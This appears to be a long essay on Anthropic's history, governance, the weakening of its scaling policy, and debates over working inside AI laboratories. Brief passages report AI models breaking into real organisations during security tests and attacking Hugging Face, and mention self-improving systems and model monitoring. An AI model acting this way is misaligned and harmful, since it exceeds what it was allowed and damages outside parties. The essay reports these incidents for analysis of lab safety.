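The first serious clash she describes was about policy. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help companies and governments coordinate on advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting. Brockman has said he wasn't serious about the idea, though the New Yorker reported that executives discussed the approach with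 at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about leaving.

In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, and Altman promised him this. Amodei then learned that Altman had also promised to resign if Brockman and Sutskever wanted him to. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but after the first, Amodei had little reason to expect that Brockman and Sutskever could remove OpenAI's leader.

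Other quarrels had little to do with the dangers of AI. Amodei wanted to keep Brockman away from the language models that became the GPT series. He was angry that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. According to Hagey, when they challenged him over where he had heard this, he denied having made the accusation. Altman told the New Yorker that this wasn't quite how he remembered the conversation, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

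Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. After two years of disputed promises, he wanted a position that didn't depend on Altman's goodwill. He also wrote a long memo contrasting companies that mainly sell products with companies that do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

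The public farewell was warm. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years. Amodei was blunter in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026).

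### Colleagues and early money

Nearly a dozen other employees left OpenAI with the Amodeis, including Jack Clark, its policy director, and researchers such as Chris Olah and Tom Brown. Unlike most new laboratories, Anthropic started with good researchers who already knew they could work together. Several had built GPT-3, the most powerful language model of its day, and had helped to work out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power.

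Their first investors were also largely people who worried about AI. The company's own announcements give the sums.

| | Series A, May 2021 | Series B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Others named | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

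When it announced the first round, Anthropic (2021) said it expected to focus on research for the immediate future. By the second round, it had around 40 staff. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism. Tallinn has since written that FTX bought $500 million of shares, which would be about 70% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The shares carried no votes, so his creditors gained no say in running Anthropic when they took over his assets.

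The founders kept their ties to Open Philanthropy when they started Anthropic. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, later went to work there. These ties made it easy for the founders to get a hearing from people with money. They also meant that some of the people best placed to judge whether Anthropic was fulfilling its purpose had a relative, an investment or a job there.

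Tallinn invested in DeepMind to have a voice and to displace investors who didn't care about the risks, but he claims less for his investment in Anthropic. He thinks the founders could have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and that they chose investors like him because they didn't want a profit-seeking fund to shape their early strategy. On this view, his money did little to speed Anthropic up and mainly gave the founders some freedom. They seem to have used that freedom in the spring of 2022, when Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude and kept it for safety research, so ChatGPT reached the public first.

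Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he thought owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn agrees that the concern about signaling approval made him hesitate, and he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky before investing. Tallinn also acknowledges that sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit.

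### What supporters thought Amodei had promised

Several early supporters believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After talking to Amodei, Moskovitz had the impression of a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei at some length in late October 2022. As he remembers it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after someone else had raised the standard. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who joined the second round, understood the same thing.

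In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that its new family of models "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Some readers thought the improvement over GPT-4 was too small to count as a meaningful advance, but later Claude models have repeatedly led the field, so this no longer works as a defence of Anthropic.

Anthropic's written position was much looser. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous technology. It also argued that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Someone who read only this essay would expect restraint but couldn't identify a specific rule that Anthropic had broken.

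Anthropic's employees have given different accounts of whether the company committed to not advancing the state of the art. Some said there had never been an explicit commitment, only what one called "de facto strategic priorities at the time". A researcher who had asked about the company's strategy before joining said he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. Another employee reportedly said that in 2022 it was widely understood that it wouldn't.

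The most likely explanation is that Amodei did describe such a policy in 2022, meant it as a plan, and abandoned it once ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. Moskovitz and Branwen spoke with him separately and are unlikely to have invented the same policy. Changing the plan may have been right, but Anthropic could have told the people who had heard about the old one, who instead learned of the change from a product launch. Some critics accuse Amodei of deliberately telling each audience what it wanted to hear, but the private conversations that people have described aren't enough to establish that.

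Much like Musk at OpenAI, Moskovitz was a rich and well-informed backer on good terms with the founder, and he was relying on his memory of a conversation. Investors can ask for a policy in writing before they send money, but there is no public sign that anyone who funded Anthropic in 2021 or 2022 asked for this policy in writing.

### Who appoints Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's founders did write down who should oversee them. The company is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. That number was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

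They reached that majority in 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO to board and Trust picks now hold majority*.

| Director | Known for | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | Investors |
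| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Microsoft and General Motors finance chief | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Trust |

On paper this is stronger than anything DeepMind's founders got from Google, because four directors chosen by neither Amodei nor the investors can outvote the other three. The four also have experience running large organisations, which most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lacked. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI risk, so they might be better at noticing that a chief executive is misleading them than at judging whether a new model is dangerous.

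Critics doubt that the trustees act independently of Anthropic's leaders. The trustees were slow to make their first appointment, and for a long time there were only three of them. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined them. One critic compared the leaders' practical influence over appointments to Altman's influence over recent ones at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee replied that the trustees' legal control is real and that taking a few months to find the right person was sensible.

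The trustees can also become close to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and then stepped down to join Anthropic. Anthropic may simply have wanted a capable lawyer, and he may have liked what he had seen. Still, a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if he owns no shares in it.

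Nobody outside Anthropic knows how its board would behave in a crisis. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel at the time reportedly assured investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. An employee says the article that reported this got many things wrong. If the assurance was accurate, it is awkward, because the Trust's main purpose is to let people without a financial interest overrule those who have one. The trustees have never publicly used their directors to block anything. Even a determined majority of directors could be defeated as OpenAI's board was, if Anthropic's staff and investors sided with Amodei.

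### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to Futurism's summary, Anthropic's central pledge was to stop training a system and refuse to release it if the company couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards.

The policy weakened in stages. Anthropic originally promised to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It had dropped that requirement by the time it released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025. A marked-up document linked from the company's website discussed the change, but the page listing the policy's versions didn't draw attention to it.

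Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the central pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

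This argument is sound but incomplete. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody followed, the world would have the same dangerous models and one fewer laboratory studying how to control them. But rivals were also racing in 2023, and a pledge to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every laboratory's safety promises as worthless. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

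Employees who had treated the policy as a safeguard were in a difficult position. One, who joined in 2021, had written down conditions under which he would resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy, misleading the public about it, and abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. After version 3.0 appeared, someone asked him why it didn't count as a violation. Anthropic had changed the policy through the policy's own amendment process, so it hadn't literally violated it. When an employee's conditions for resigning depend on a company document, the company can change those conditions by rewriting the document. The employee still thinks Anthropic is a very good way to help AI go well, and says he would have quit long ago if he didn't.

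Like OpenAI, Anthropic had offered some departing employees severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or disclose the ban. OpenAI abandoned its terms in May 2024. Anthropic dealt with its own only in July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised the matter publicly.

### What the founders still refused to do

Within two weeks of dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic accepted heavy losses to keep a different commitment, its limits on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove the limits, and Fortune reported on 6 March that Anthropic had confirmed the designation. Anthropic sued the Trump administration after being shut out of Pentagon business. Its investors were divided over the dispute, which shows that Amodei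 wasn't simply doing what they wanted.

A chief executive who cared only about revenue would probably have signed. Nobody at Anthropic had to persuade Amodei to refuse, whereas Alex Turner spent months trying to persuade senior colleagues at Google to insist on similar limits, and failed. However, the case concerned what a government might do with AI, not the main reason for founding Anthropic, which was the danger that developers might lose control of AI systems. Refusing a customer is also easier than stopping research, because a laboratory that loses a contract can still keep up with its rivals.

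The dispute damaged relations between the laboratories. Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work. According to Hagey, Amodei wrote on Slack that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that its conduct fitted a pattern he had often seen from Altman. He later apologised for a leaked memo that called OpenAI's staff "gullible". At a summit in New Delhi that February, Altman and Amodei had touched elbows when the Indian prime minister and the technology executives on stage joined hands. Anything like the merge-and-assist clause would have required the two men to trust each other.

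Anthropic did slow some of its work that summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy didn't require this, so its leaders deserve some credit. But OpenAI, whose leaders Amodei had left, also paused training after its own models attacked Hugging Face. Any company that had just found its models breaking into other people's computers would have had good reason to stop and check.

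### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their successors, and he proposed three steps: laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

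In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic had promised to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act, if the evidence suggested that advanced AI would be very hard to control. The essay came close to doing this. Critics had complained that the company never explained what evidence would be enough, and as recently as July 2025 Amodei had said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that there would be no way to control the technology. His essay came about six weeks after he and many laboratory employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he was adding to an existing campaign.

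Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who was running a rival laboratory and had spent two years suing Altman, posted "Dario is right". The Indian news agency ANI reported both responses. Demis Hassabis's earlier proposal for a US standards body had much the same aim but relied more on the state.

Amodei got more from Altman with this essay than with his list of demands in 2019. Altman's promise was public this time, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators two months later. Running a competitor probably helped Amodei. Altman could overlook a subordinate's complaint about a contract, but if he had ignored the essay, customers and legislators would have compared OpenAI with Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack also helped, and may have mattered more, since OpenAI badly needed to show that it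 was taking precautions. Musk's endorsement was easy to give because it committed him to nothing.

The essay can also be read as serving Anthropic's interests, since a company at or near the front of a race keeps its position and saves money if everyone slows down together. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, and a slowdown could be a good idea whoever gains from it. But his commitment on evaluators left Anthropic free to keep training models at its usual speed, and the two steps that would slow progress depended on other people.

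### A success, or another competitor

Anthropic is arguably the strategy's main success, because concerned people ended up in charge. They no longer had to get access to a leader, persuade him and hope that he had the authority to act. The adviser in the earlier invented example had about a 9% chance of success. If that adviser becomes the chief executive, success depends only on whether the decision survives later pressure to reverse it, which has a 30% chance. Anthropic's record fits this quite well. Its leaders were free to adopt a pledge to pause, but they gave it up when rivals were close behind.

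A founder who no longer has to please a chief executive still faces pressure from the investors who pay for the computers. Amodei acknowledged this in a message about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that the prospect of future funding could give such investors "some soft power", even without formal rights, and make their requests harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could raise without agreeing to conditions, and then holding firm.

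Anthropic's supporters also credit it with raising its rivals' safety standards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework five months after that. The timing supports this claim, but Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that the similarity doesn't prove Anthropic's policy led to the others, because all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. If rivals do copy Anthropic, they may also copy its decision to stop promising to pause.

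Dubach describes Anthropic, valued at $380 billion five years after its founding, as one of the most aggressive developers at the frontier. Its founders had helped show at OpenAI that larger models worked better, then started another company that had to build larger models to survive. Some critics think these two decisions sped up AI so much that no safety research could make up for it. They haven't measured the speed-up, and Google and OpenAI would have competed fiercely anyway. But a third strong laboratory gives the other two another reason to hurry, and Kaplan used this sort of reason to explain why Anthropic couldn't pause.

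Defenders answer that if everyone worried about AI risk refused to work at the frontier, the people left would be those who worried least, and that a modest delay wouldn't be worth it. This is a good argument for having concerned people at leading laboratories but a weaker one for founding a new laboratory, since the Amodeis and their colleagues already worked at OpenAI. But staying would have meant working under a chief executive they didn't trust, and the safety researchers who did stay were still asking for the computing power they had been promised when they resigned in 2024.

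The founders' third option was a smaller organisation that concentrated on research and sold little, which was close to what OpenAI announced on their behalf in December 2020. It would have added less to the race, but it would have had to either study other companies' models with their permission or rely on donors. One of the largest donors, Bankman-Fried, had no more money to give after FTX collapsed. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him, though he accepts that the difference may not be visible yet.

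## What closeness cost, and the case for and against seeking it now

Arguments over Tallinn's investment in Anthropic and the $30 million grant to OpenAI are mostly about whether the money made dangerous systems arrive sooner. Critics say that closeness to the laboratories did other harm. It may have made the companies look more trustworthy than they were, discouraged criticism, and left people judging companies that employed or paid their friends. It may also have drawn effort away from work with the public and legislators. Some of these claims are well documented, and others are guesswork.

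### Respectability

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who criticised the OpenAI grant in 2017, thought its main benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried about how the grant would look to newcomers, rather than to people who already knew the field. Someone deciding a year later where to put money or effort would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and conclude that the funder approved of it. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy also funded smaller safety organisations, and if none of them openly criticised OpenAI, he thought, the newcomer would take their silence for agreement.

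Commenters asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted. One couldn't recall anyone citing Open Philanthropy's involvement as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. It was also suggested that OpenAI might just have wanted Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman replied that OpenAI could have invited him over to talk, without any large hidden downside. A donor who takes a board seat also visibly supports the organisation.

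The commenters are probably right about investors. Microsoft is unlikely to have put billions into OpenAI because a charitable funder had approved of it. Hoffman's argument is stronger for recruits who cared about AI risk and looked to effective altruist organisations for advice. 80,000 Hours recommended OpenAI from 2017 and later advertised its jobs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism, thought many readers took these advertisements as approval of the company. This was a guess, and he said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of readers did.

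### Silence

The best evidence of silence comes from contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements banned criticism, and a similar restriction came to light at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was barred for life from criticising Google. On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, who had also just resigned, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Current staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

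British law voids any such term to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. But an employee who thinks Google is moving recklessly without breaking any law might not know whether a warning would be protected. One employee told The Washington Post that if the clause couldn't be enforced, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

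Agreements like these also make a lack of criticism harder to interpret. Suppose six people leave a laboratory with serious complaints, and each has a 50% chance of going public if free to do so. The chance that outsiders hear nothing is less than 2%. If a contract lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of hearing nothing rises to about 74%. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, guessed that most of the researchers who left OpenAI in its earlier years had signed such agreements, and argued that their silence was therefore not much evidence that they had been content.

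People can also hold back without a contract, because they want to keep a relationship. This is harder to document, and the evidence here comes from one person. After Altman's return in November 2023, an AI safety advocate publicly admitted that it was difficult to take a strong public stand alone, because the job included acting as a friendly representative of the field. The advocate imagined that many others were in the same position, and thought people had avoided useful actions for years because OpenAI might have seen those actions as hostile.

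The sources show that some people feel pressure to keep quiet, but not how many, and surveys don't help much. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since updated) draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts. One asked whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable, and its podcast 80k After Hours read out 11 anonymous answers. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, and the question was about harm from the work, not self-censorship. Some of the people it consulted did warn that laboratory staff may change their views because of the people around them rather than because of good arguments. The Post's report on Google rested on a contract and interviews with two current employees, though dozens of staff had discussed the clause internally.

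OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have added to the pressure. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement within it. OpenAI replied that its internal safety debates were "often spirited and highly critical", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

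Both sides could be right, because staff may argue freely with their managers and still be nervous about talking to anyone outside the company. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said OpenAI had dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI says it found a more serious breach of trust, which it has not described.

Access sometimes produces more public information. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, METR's investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices before publishing their report on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that refused all contact with OpenAI would have had much less to publish.

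### Friends, relatives and shareholders

The field is small, so people who know enough to judge a laboratory often know its leaders. In the comments under Hoffman's essay, for example, a critic of his argument disclosed a friendship with the person who was the closest link between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy.

80,000 Hours has closer ties. Its review of jobs at AI companies refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky on how the companies can reduce risk. A footnote discloses that Open Philanthropy is 80,000 Hours' largest funder and that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The review also suggests that Anthropic's scaling policy influenced its rivals, and cites AI Lab Watch's scorecard, which ranked Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks.

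The ties are real, but the inference that they biased 80,000 Hours' advice in Anthropic's favour is not especially strong. The scorecard wasn't the organisation's own work, and it has also criticised Anthropic severely.

Readers can only weigh a conflict of interest if they know about it. Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's links to OpenAI's staff with the grant in March 2017. That August it generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of its earlier disclosures, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff must still report such relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. Open Philanthropy says that some public disclosures had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees, and that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing "some of our best chances at impact".

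The second reason is a good defence of making such grants, but it does little to justify keeping the connections private. Internal reporting lets Open Philanthropy's managers correct for bias, but it doesn't help a student choosing a career or a journalist looking for an independent expert. Open Philanthropy allows exceptions when a relationship matters to understanding a grant, so it might still have disclosed Karnofsky's links to OpenAI under the new policy.

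Money can affect judgement even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. Staff receive shares and high salaries, and some find it hard to leave when they think they should. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a laboratory. It also tells job applicants that most employees who praise their company's work are honest, but that companies tend to end up with staff who believe in that work.

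### The public and the legislators

The time that people concerned about AI risk spent advising executives could have gone to voters or lawmakers, and by late 2026 that looked like a missed opportunity. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, wrote that two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. She also listed Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope as supporters of tighter limits. In *It’s still up to us in 2027* (2026), she added that members of Congress had put forward several proposals to slow the most advanced work.

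However, support in 2026 doesn't mean a campaign in 2017 would have worked. Most people then had never used a system like ChatGPT, and no laboratory's agents had broken into another company. Karnofsky's fear that loud campaigns would alienate AI researchers was also reasonable. The missed opportunity was probably small at first and much larger after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when politicians began asking for advice and the public had a product to react to.

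The relationships may also have displaced political work, and it seems more likely that they made funders less willing to do it than that they used up the money for it. The $30 million might not have gone to political work otherwise. One of Hoffman's commenters suggested that no other AI organisation could have absorbed so much, though that wasn't the reason Open Philanthropy gave. A funder can pay for both a board seat and a lobbying campaign, but it may hesitate to lobby for strict rules on a company whose trust it is trying to keep.

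### The quarrel over the job board

After the OpenAI board crisis, some effective altruists argued that they had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade trying to please OpenAI, and had failed badly. They wanted to stay on friendly terms with the companies but also start putting pressure on them. Their suggestions included an open letter about Altman's conduct, a thorough investigation of it, more government scrutiny, and gentle but probing conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter demanding that the directors resign. Others thought pressure would backfire, because Altman was an experienced political operator who had just beaten two senior members of the movement.

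The dispute became more practical in July 2024, when Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI jobs. He cited the missing compute, the exit agreements and Helen Toner's account of Altman's dealings with the board. He wrote that OpenAI had had its "opportunity to be taken on faith" and had "failed". He didn't want to cut off all contact. He thought some people could still do good there, but that they needed unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a public list of vacancies was a poor way to find them.

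Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he replied that the board listed jobs because they were useful, and that a listing did not mean the company was good. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors. He also thought talented people should work on safety at OpenAI even if they lacked political power and had lower priority than the teams making models more capable.

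The two men then discussed how to tell a real safety job from a fake one. Raemon read an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher and guessed, with 60% confidence, that the work was mostly about making models more capable. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI changed the team's stated goal to focus less on safety. Raemon thought it made little sense to trust a job description from a company that had broken its written promise of computing power.

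Barnes's test is useful because outsiders can apply it, but it measures whether a team produces research, not whether anyone at OpenAI acts on it. The Superalignment team published experiments and still didn't get the chips it had been promised. In October 2026 OpenAI pointed to its many publications on monitoring models' reasoning just after firing three people who had worked on the problem.

A commenter called Elizabeth doubted that anyone who would do good work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them the company was hiring. She thought the listing would mostly reassure people who were hesitating, and that a disclaimer might make the job look even more important. This is a strong argument against listing jobs at well-known companies, but it is weaker for security engineers, who may never have thought of their skills as relevant to AI risk.

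Participants also disagreed about how blunt a warning should be. Cotton-Barratt wanted 80,000 Hours to keep jobs at organisations it was happy to support separate from other jobs that might do good. He favoured courteous wording, partly because harsh public criticism can turn small disputes into large ones. Oliver Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its main job if it can't give bad ratings. He noted that many people had trusted effective altruists' good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried. His draft warning likened working on safety at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does, a comparison Cotton-Barratt kept in his own, milder version.

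Barnes rewrote the notices on OpenAI's listings within two days of Raemon's post. Raemon called the change an improvement but "still pretty insufficient", and almost three weeks later another reader couldn't find the notice. 80,000 Hours and others continued to list some OpenAI jobs. In June 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a separate service, was advertising a $325,000 job modelling catastrophic risks on OpenAI's Preparedness team.

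### Working inside, but not to win over the boss

80,000 Hours calls the question "complicated", but still thinks that a job at a leading AI company is the best way for some of its readers to reduce the danger. It favours jobs in safety research, security and the design of company safety policies, where staff have better models, more computing power and more information than they would outside. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs there unless they strongly trust the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly speed up dangerous technology.

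80,000 Hours has changed the reasons it gives for taking jobs at AI laboratories. Brundage's 2017 guide gave influence as a reason to seek such jobs. In June 2023, the first version of the 80,000 Hours review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach to governance among the advantages. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that the events of the following year had made 80,000 Hours more worried about these jobs. In the current version, 80,000 Hours now warns that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it can be a bonus.

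80,000 Hours also rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do the same work anyway. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, so the person who accepts will probably get more done than the runner-up would have, and cause more harm if the work is harmful. The organisation tells readers who do accept to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to resign.

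Critics of working inside the laboratories think the safety jobs are a mistake too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay answering people who were considering these jobs, argues that no laboratory has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't change the odds much. If researchers make an important discovery, their contracts may stop them from taking it elsewhere. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* records an earlier complaint to 80,000 Hours that some laboratory jobs it listed looked like lobbying or engineering support. 80,000 Hours now says it does not list jobs at the leading companies that mainly involve making AI more capable.

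### Contact on conditions, backed by pressure

Others would stay in contact with laboratories but make their cooperation depend on things outsiders can check. Paul Christiano took this view when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Dario Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators fits it. Admitting evaluators also requires clear rules about publication. In November 2026 Rodriguez had to discuss a redacted version of METR's report on Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026).

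DeepMind's staff in Britain want the freedom to speak. One told The Washington Post that public statements by employees are "often … the only way that people find out about the harms", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not hold people who left to its lifetime ban on criticism. A few days later Google said it had removed the lifetime ban for new employees, but left existing contracts unchanged.

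Kirsch said he had complained formally inside the company about the clause in September and nothing had happened. Google's reassurance came nine days after he and Liguori went public. This timing is good evidence that publicity worked better than a private complaint, though Google didn't say exactly when it had changed the terms for new staff and may have decided to do so before they went public.

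Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' main podcast, wants people to combine inside access with open pressure. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that staff should object loudly and sometimes resign in public, while journalists and experts expose bad behaviour. He thinks this works because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing talented staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". He calls the results so far "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. He advocates such campaigns, so he has a reason to be optimistic about them, but OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements supports his view.

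### Evidence that should change people's minds

| View | What its supporters should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw help and apply pressure | Companies give way to publicity, resignations and legal threats, and seldom to private advice | A company makes a costly concession after private advice alone, or pressure mainly drives safety staff out |
| Work inside, in selected jobs | Safety and security teams do useful work that outsiders couldn't, even under poor leadership | These teams lose resources, stop publishing or move to product work |
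| Stay in contact, on conditions | Companies keep promises that outsiders can check more often than private ones | Companies drop published promises just as easily, or stop evaluators from reporting bad results |

People who favour pressure need to explain why OpenAI dropped its exit terms for departing staff but did not give up scarce chips. Those who favour working inside need to explain the end of the Superalignment team, though they can reply that security work and the reports on new models continued, and that 80,000 Hours no longer promises its readers much influence over decisions.

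People who want conditions can cite OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, which it promised publicly and then signed. But Anthropic published its pledge to pause, and still dropped it when rivals were close behind. Publishing a promise makes it easier to notice when a company changes its mind, but the company doesn't necessarily suffer for it.

Wiblin reported that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which the US commerce secretary would personally have to ask one court in Washington to halt a model's training. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft also overrode many state safety laws and seemed intended to stop states from halting dangerous models themselves. Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had good reason to fear giving the Trump administration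 wide discretion, but he thought states should keep the power to halt dangerous models.

After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the problem to communication, and the company said it would rewrite the part about state laws. By early November it had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not stop training or deployment. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting. If they win that power back for the states, it will be a larger concession than any laboratory staff have obtained through criticism alone.
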